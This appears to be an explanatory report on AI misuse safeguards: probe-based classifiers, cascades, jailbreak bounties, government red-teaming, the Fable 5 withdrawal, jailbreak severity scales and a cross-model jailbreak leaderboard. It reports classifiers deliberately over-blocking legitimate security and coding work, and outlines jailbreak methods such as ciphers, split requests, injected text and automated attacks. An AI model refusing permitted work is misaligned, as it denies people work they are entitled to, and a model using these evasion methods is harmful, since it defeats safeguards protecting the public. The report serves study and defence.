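While a language model processes each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that uses these numbers. It multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

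p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The main model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

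Training a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word wouldn't trigger it. They also weighted each position in the text in proportion to e^(score), so that the positions the probe scored as most harmful counted most in training. The harmless opening of a harmful answer then has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm carries a heavy penalty.

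On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless science questions.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

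The combination beat both a single classifier and a pair of ordinary classifiers, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that probes are harder to fool, since an attacker would have to manipulate the model's internal activity as well as its answer. This is plausible, but the test attacks were collected before the probe existed, so they can't establish it.

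The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. With a first stage that costs practically nothing, the example becomes

0.055 × $300 = $16.50

This is about an eighth of $130, which agrees with the eightfold saving Cunningham and colleagues report over the earlier cascade. Their headline figure, a 40-fold saving, compares the final system with the single exchange classifier, and part of it comes from a newer model and more efficient software. The saving over the 2025 design is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

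### What 1,700 hours did and did not find

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Some of the refused requests were presumably real attacks, so the false positive rate should be lower still. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% in the first paper. But the 2025 design that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for comparison refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one, whose big improvement was that it used less compute.

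People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. This is the lowest rate of the four, but it is based on a single discovery. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests, and the systems protected different models. The final version is probably harder to break than the 2025 design, but these results are not conclusive.

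No one found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model, so Cunningham and colleagues say that no one found a universal jailbreak. But elsewhere in the paper they define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the target questions. The single vulnerability worked on more than five of the eight, so it may well qualify by that definition.

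Even by the stricter standard, finding nothing in 1,736 hours is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. Fifteen people working full-time would put in 580 hours in a week. This estimate assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a jailbreak, although the February challenge suggests that people are much more likely to find one in their fortieth hour than in their first.

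Bounties also miss jailbreaks that more skilled attackers can find. No participant found a method that got all eight questions answered when the two-stage cascade ran without the probe, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Government testers and standing bounties

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, have tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both before and after the models' release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received design documents, lists of known weaknesses and unprotected models for comparison. They could also read the classifiers' scores directly, an advantage that Nasr and colleagues gave their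 attacking programs too.

The testers found that injected text could mislead the early classifiers. They also got past the classifiers with ciphers and requests split into pieces, and they built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak until it was universal. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but it redesigned the safeguards after one universal jailbreak because a patch would have left similar attacks working. A redesign causes less disruption before release, which is probably the best argument for testing then. Anthropic doesn't report how many hours the institutes spent, so readers can't compare their success rate with that of the bounty hunters.

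Anthropic also kept paying for public reports. In May 2025 it offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released, and later that month it moved the programme to Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). The safeguards report gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000. At the maximum, a jailbreak that takes 50 hours pays $520 an hour, which should persuade many skilled people to report one, though the sum would matter little to a hostile government. Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days of a report, while a new design takes weeks or months.

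UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports what the institute believes is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks of constitutional classifiers, though the paper doesn't specify which version of the classifiers. The attack took months to develop, and the institute ran it on accounts exempt from bans. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a filter that judges each exchange separately can't detect a long series of failed attempts. Anthropic has since added measures against the attack.

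### Subjects and routes without protection

The classifiers cover only a few kinds of harm. When Anthropic introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they were meant to stop extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not other kinds of harm, jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or the release of single facts that anyone can look up. The classifiers on the newer Claude Fable 5 also cover cybersecurity. None of them would stop the garden shop's chatbot from writing a rude poem or promising a discount.

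Protection also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) listed real-time classifiers among the protections for Claude Opus 4.6 but not among those for the older Claude Sonnet 4, which was still on sale. Anthropic also exempts some customers with a legitimate need after checking them by hand.

Other gaps were accidental. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the gap did not show up in the records. Anthropic later had a model check the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming.

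During the 2024 bounty, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The bug made it appear that one participant had found a universal jailbreak. A shop could make similar mistakes by screening messages on its website but not in its phone app, or by logging the filter's verdicts without acting on them. Testing the filter on its own wouldn't reveal either mistake, so the shop should send its test attacks through every route customers can use.

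### What a developer can copy

Developers can easily copy the idea of judging an answer in context. Suppose the shop's chatbot writes, "Yes, that applies to your order too." This is harmless if the customer asked about free delivery but expensive if she asked about a 50% discount. An output filter that receives only the answer can't distinguish these cases, so the shop should also send it the customer's messages. Guard models that developers run themselves, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, can judge the exchange against the shop's own policy.

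Cascades carry over too. With the prices and message lengths from the earlier screening example, a million checks cost about $30 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $2,400 with Claude Fable 5.2. If the shop ran Haiku on everything and sent the most suspicious 2% to Fable, it would pay

$30 + 0.02 × $2,400 = $78

The shop would have Fable check only the doubtful cases, for about 3% of the price of using it on everything. The shop should set the first threshold by checking how many known attacks reach the second stage, since Fable can't catch an attack that Haiku doesn't pass on.

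The shop can also write down what its filter should allow. Sharma and colleagues found that a longer and clearer list of harmless content reduced false alarms. The shop's list might include questions about weedkiller, complaints about stolen parcels and requests to cancel an order. A language model could turn each entry into a hundred test messages in an afternoon. Any shop can use these messages to find what its filter wrongly blocks, though few need to train a classifier on them.

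*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer technique that may be a partial substitute for probes. After each response, Anthropic asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

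A developer could do something similar by adding a question to the end of each conversation and hiding the reply from the customer. The shop's software would add the question every time, so a jailbreak couldn't prevent the check, as it could in Anthropic's AcmeFinBot example. The jailbreak could still influence the result, because the model doing the check has just read the attack. The check also comes after the answer, so it is better for choosing which conversations staff should read than for blocking customers.

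Most developers can't use probes, because companies that rent out models don't normally share activations. A developer who runs an open-weight model can read its activations and could train a probe cheaply, but would need thousands of labelled exchanges and a new probe for each new model. Few developers could afford the testing either. Anthropic paid out a total of $150,000 in its first bounty and the February challenge, and experts still broke a more advanced version later.

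## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreak severity

Anthropic's bounties measured how much effort it takes to break its classifiers, but not how serious a particular break is. In June 2026, a disagreement about the seriousness of a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a new model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, the US government restricted it three days later because of the jailbreak, and customers regained access on 1 July.

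### What Anthropic released

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software, with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers meant to keep that ability from the public.

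When the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by collecting its answers, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on the two models for 30 days, even for business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

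Red-teaming before the launch had mostly gone well. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, although by the calculation applied to the earlier bounty, that result is compatible with one about every 330 hours. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, both plain and disguised with 30 publicly known techniques, and it complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this and said that it probably couldn't prevent such jailbreaks completely.

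### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon's researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who took concerns to senior officials that week, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. It's unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

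Accounts of the next day differ. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the company got a call at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat.

The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched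 off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed what he called "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fable 5 has more safeguards but remained unavailable, presumably because anyone could use it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of their "diversion risks", the risks that they would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

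### Whether the bypass justified the order

The White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's case in a post on X, summarised in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He said that a highly credible partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A White House official quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings. According to the same report, Amodei asked for more time and information, which differs somewhat from Sacks's claim that he refused.

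Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the method. They have published no evidence of this, and Anthropic says they never raised it in talks with the company.

Anthropic's own warnings gave officials some reason to act. The company had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. An official who learned of one hole in those safeguards might reasonably have feared others. A two-week withdrawal is also easier to reverse than an attack on a hospital. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that Anthropic's own marketing had supplied the legal grounds for the order.

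Anthropic responded on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow and said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It argued that no leading company could release a new model if governments recalled models over findings like this.

The fuller account on 30 June mentioned the exploit code, which the first statement had left out. But Anthropic reported that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker would have gained nothing from those particular answers.

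It is still unclear what the method could have done with harder software. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the commentator thezvi, proposes an experiment to settle this. Testers would take valuable, unpatched code containing a flaw that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it through Fable 5 with the bypass, and others would try with the two weaker models. If only the first person succeeded, the government was right to worry. Anthropic says the method unlocked no abilities unique to Mythos, but its posts don't describe a test like this.

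The public evidence favours Anthropic on the finding itself. The order was also poorly matched to the danger, because if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have gone on using the bypass. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026). The legal basis is also unsettled, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses whether a company "exports" anything when a model answers a foreigner's prompt.

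### What a block rate of over 99% measures

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only that technique, and nobody knows what share of all jailbreaks fail against Fable 5.

One would expect a classifier trained against a known attack to score high when tested on the same attack. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made, how much their wording varied or whether anyone adapted the attack to the defence, as Nasr and colleagues did in their tests.

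The remaining fraction of a percent also doesn't measure how much harm gets through. Someone who keeps trying may eventually succeed, but Anthropic says the information that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the department had treated as inadequate.

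The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic says the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, so the fix inconveniences honest programmers while preventing little harm.

### What the classifiers are meant to block

After the return, Anthropic published the four categories its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to distinguish:

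| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
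| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary of what is blocked therefore reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic says Amazon's bypass fell within this margin, which it made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The line between the second and third categories is hard to enforce. Before the model has examined a program, a classifier can't determine whether the model will find a flaw that other models would miss. Afterwards, the classifier would need information on what those other models can do, which changes with each release. This is probably one reason classifiers block so much low-risk work.

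These classifiers don't cover fraud unless it involves malware or something similar. Anthropic also doesn't try to stop users from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, so the garden shop should never put a password or a secret discount code there.

The average of under 5% of sessions triggering the classifiers is misleading for people who test security professionally. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 sessions involve security work and all of them trigger the classifiers. The average is only 4%, but the security workers never get the model they are paying for. The security-testing firm CovertSwarm makes the same complaint in *Claude Fable 5*, saying that the blocked 5% "is the job" for such users. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks once requests fall back to that model. Unless these users qualify for Mythos 5, they might as well use an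 Opus model directly and avoid the interruptions.

### Handling refusals and rerouting

A developer who calls Fable 5 from an application has to set up the rerouting. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request returns a normal response with the success code 200 and a `stop_reason` of "refusal". If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the response is empty. Monitoring that counts only errors will miss these refusals, and the shop's customer may see a blank reply. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 behave the same way.

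The response normally gives one of five categories, though the field can be empty:

| Category | Subject | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware, exploits and similar | No |
| `bio` | Biological harm | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Copying the model's internal reasoning into its answer | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

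Anthropic charges for refusals in the categories where it measures few false positives. This makes large-scale probing more expensive without billing many innocent users. Cybersecurity refusals are free, which suggests that they include many more false positives.

The `reasoning_extraction` category can catch harmless requests. If the shop asks a model to fill in a `reasoning` field before its verdict, the classifier may block the request. Anthropic doesn't recommend another model for these cases, so the developer should ask for a short explanation instead.

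For other refusals, the simplest remedy is to set the `fallbacks` parameter to "default". Anthropic's servers then retry the request on the model the company recommends for that category of refusal, if there is one. Developers can instead name up to three models themselves. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted choices for Fable 5. The parameter is still in beta and doesn't work on every cloud or with Haiku 5.5, but Anthropic's software library can retry the request from the developer's side.

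After a conversation falls back to the second model, later messages usually go straight to that model for about an hour. Those responses don't contain the marker that shows a switch, so a shop that counts markers will underestimate how often customers get the weaker model. Anthropic's usage records show which model answered each message.

The retry can also undo a safeguard. Anthropic tells developers who screen messages with Haiku 5.5 to treat a refusal by the screen as a sign of harm. If the shop applies the automatic retry to all its calls, a second model may answer the screening question after a refusal and return "false", which lets the message through. The screen should have its own connection without the retry.

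Fallback only starts when a classifier refuses a request. If a model is overloaded or switched off, the application gets an error, so a shop that relied on Fable 5 in June would have needed separate code to move to another model. Calls that a tool makes to a model need their own fallback setting. If the fallback model has reached its usage limit, the customer gets the original refusal.

A classifier can also interrupt an answer that the customer has already begun to read. Without a fallback, the application should discard the partial answer and remove it from the screen. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* adds that the same model will keep refusing until the developer removes or rewords the message that caused the refusal, or clears the conversation. Its sample code clears the whole conversation, but removing only that message is usually better for the customer because the shop's chatbot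 would otherwise forget their order.

Sometimes the model itself declines in ordinary text. These refusals have no code and don't trigger the fallback. The shop can find them by searching for the fixed refusal sentence from its system prompt.

### Anthropic's severity scale

During the dispute, neither side could point to an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

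- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the same method works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the method needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the method.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

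Suppose a tester spends a month looking for jailbreaks and finds one that gets a model to locate a critical flaw in software used by thousands of online shops. No other tool can find the flaw, and the jailbreak works on nothing else. She tells only the model's maker.

| Axis | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, the maximum | Expert-level result with severe consequences |
| Breadth | 0 | Works on a single vulnerability |
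| Ease of weaponisation | High | Works on the first try and needs no special skill |
| Discoverability | 0 | A trusted reporter has kept it confidential |

The two zeros keep the total low, but reviewers could raise the level. Anthropic gives the example of a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. A year later, once every scanner detects the flaw, the capability gain is zero and the same jailbreak drops to CJS-0, even if the method is widely available online by then.

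If, as Anthropic says, the Fable 5 bypass gave users nothing they couldn't get from other models, it would also be rated CJS-0. A weakness of the scale is that it counts only the gain someone has demonstrated, so a tester who tries a powerful method only on easy targets will record none. Reviewers should have to try a method on hard targets before scoring its gain as zero. Without that requirement, the scale would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the government.

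### The Frontier Model Forum's draft

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own framework. It also covers only cybersecurity, and its four factors closely resemble Anthropic's. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the main differences lie in how the scores work:

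| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Capability gain has a maximum of 4 | Each factor runs from 0 to 3 |
| Combination | Adds all four scores | Groups gain and scope as severity, and ease of deployment and discovery as likelihood, then adds the two |
| Role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring | Sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

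The floor and ceiling should stop easy but nearly useless jailbreaks from outranking dangerous ones. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that gives a small gain but scores high on the other three axes could get a higher total than one that gives a very large gain but scores low on them.

The Forum also scores discovery differently, giving a zero when finding the method takes a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure. The tester in the example needed only a month and an ordinary account, so her jailbreak would probably score above zero. Anthropic's draft gives it a zero because she kept quiet about it. The Forum's approach seems safer here, since someone else could find the same method the following month.

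The Forum gives the top score for scope to a method that works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. If a jailbreak scores zero on any factor, developers should still handle it under their usual policies and security practices. Both frameworks compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so companies will need to date each rating and redo old ones.

The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test this version against different jailbreaks. A developer could use the four factors now to decide which reports to read first, but writing the ratings into a contract would be premature.

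### Reporting a jailbreak

A common severity scale is of limited use if reports don't reach the people who can fix the problem. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme on HackerOne for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and they can publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

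Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe other routes for reporting jailbreaks as narrower in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic and OpenAI run paid programmes for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers have to apply and accept confidentiality terms that can last indefinitely. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

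Companies have a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until it is fixed, because anyone can use a published one. Secrecy is harder to justify after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers be allowed to describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed, and to notify governments and other affected companies in the meantime. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

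Their main criticism is that companies judge the severity of jailbreaks reported in their own products and decide when, or whether, to fix them. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has an incentive to call a jailbreak minor. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and says that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity and don't guarantee that they will act. The conflict of interest he describes is real, although FAR.AI would itself gain influence from stricter rules.

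Neither severity framework removes it. Publishing the criteria makes a dishonest score easier to spot, but only for someone who knows the details of the jailbreak. Anthropic has promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. But Anthropic itself still confirms the jailbreak, and the promise includes no deadline for less severe cases.

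Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, score them and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would give companies a limited time to fix the problem before publication. Software security has had a coordinator of this kind, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though companies can still ignore those reports.

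A clearinghouse might have changed the course of the Fable 5 case. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak when the order arrived. If both sides had had the same written report and an outside severity score, they could at least have argued about the same facts and taken longer than 90 minutes to do so.

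## One set of jailbreaks run against four companies' models

A business that uses another company's model also relies on the model's built-in safeguards. The developer guides mostly take these for granted. Model makers tend to compare a new model's safeguards with its predecessor's, which doesn't help a buyer choose between companies.

In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same jailbreaks against models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two.

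### 1,500 attacks and 360 forbidden requests

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted each one, because companies often block exact copies of well-known attacks. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a forbidden request on their own. The others strengthen an attack by adding context, changing the form of the request or sending a fixed follow-up message.

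The techniques combine into more than 100 million different attacks, so FAR.AI tested a sample. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500 from techniques that had worked well before. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers because those would have cost too much to run at this scale.

The 360 forbidden requests include 72 on each of five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half state a harmful aim openly. The other half, which outside experts reviewed, ask for technical details that have little legitimate use.

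GPT-5.4-mini graded every answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was and how much of the expected harmful information it contained. An attack succeeded on a request only if the answer passed all three checks. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one subject (54 of 72).

To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on 8 requests per subject, then on 24, and dropped it if it succeeded on fewer than half. This should have discarded few effective attacks, since one that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first round.

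### Hundreds of jailbreaks or none

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Requests answered without a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | 15 of 360 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | 1 of 360 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 | 1 of 360 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 | 0 of 360 |

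Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one subject. The expert hadn't tailored them to any particular model, so someone who concentrated on Grok could probably do better.

For the last column, FAR.AI sent each request ten times in its original wording and counted the request if any of the ten answers passed the grader. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), says Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". That is true of universal jailbreaks, but GPT-5.6 Sol apparently answered one cyber request without a jailbreak, unless the grader made a mistake.

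A newer version of a model can be safer in one subject and no safer in others. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, they included at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3.

### What the prices mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figures exclude the cost of building the tool.

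Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success, correcting for near-duplicate jailbreaks. They put the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore misleading when it says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every subject.

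The $14,200 is a lower limit that depends on the size of the test. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, up to about 300,000 of 100 million possible attacks would work. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many attacks without success, the dollar limit would have doubled, although the models would have been no safer.

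Nor is $14,200 much money to a government or a well-funded terrorist group. It is less than Anthropic's top bounty for a universal jailbreak.

### Why biology was harder

The companies' systems blocked some requests before the model began to answer. At this stage, all four blocked at least 80% of the undisguised biology requests, but Google and SpaceXAI blocked none of the requests about explosives or cyberattacks. Those two companies evidently know how to build such filters but hadn't extended them to every dangerous subject.

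Blocking requests before the model begins to answer doesn't explain all the results, though. OpenAI's systems blocked hardly any chemistry requests at that stage, yet no attack on GPT-5.6 Sol was universal in chemistry. SpaceXAI blocked 39% of chemistry requests, and chemistry was still one of Grok's weak subjects.

The grader may also have missed some successes in biology. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the grader had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes, including a third of those in biology. At that rate, an attack that got a harmful answer to every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The ten jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 show that the threshold could be reached, but the grader's errors make the absence of biology jailbreaks weaker evidence that the models resist them.

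Because of the same errors, FAR.AI probably undercounted the jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini in other subjects. The errors are less likely to explain the zero counts for Anthropic and OpenAI. When staff checked 200 randomly chosen answers from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no successful jailbreaks.

### No count of harmless requests refused

Timm and colleagues didn't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests. A model that refused everything would share first place on the leaderboard.

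This omission matters most for Fable 5. FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, soon after it returned from withdrawal with a stricter cybersecurity classifier that also flags more harmless requests. Anthropic's systems blocked all the undisguised harmful requests before the model began to answer, but they may also have blocked harmless requests from honest users.

The garden shop has particular reason to check, because it sells fertiliser and pesticides. FAR.AI's outside experts disagreed most about the requests about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and legitimate questions overlap. The shop could send each model a few hundred real customer questions about these products and count the refusals.

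### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI has turned its test into a proposed industry rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, companies should have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds tested can reliably get usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models, so even an undemanding standard would be useful. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet its standard.

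A failure is informative because other companies already stop the same attacks with defences they have described publicly. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers:

- filters on inputs and outputs that can read encoded text and take account of the whole conversation
- monitors that check the model's hidden reasoning and its activations
- training that makes the model put the developer's instructions above the user's

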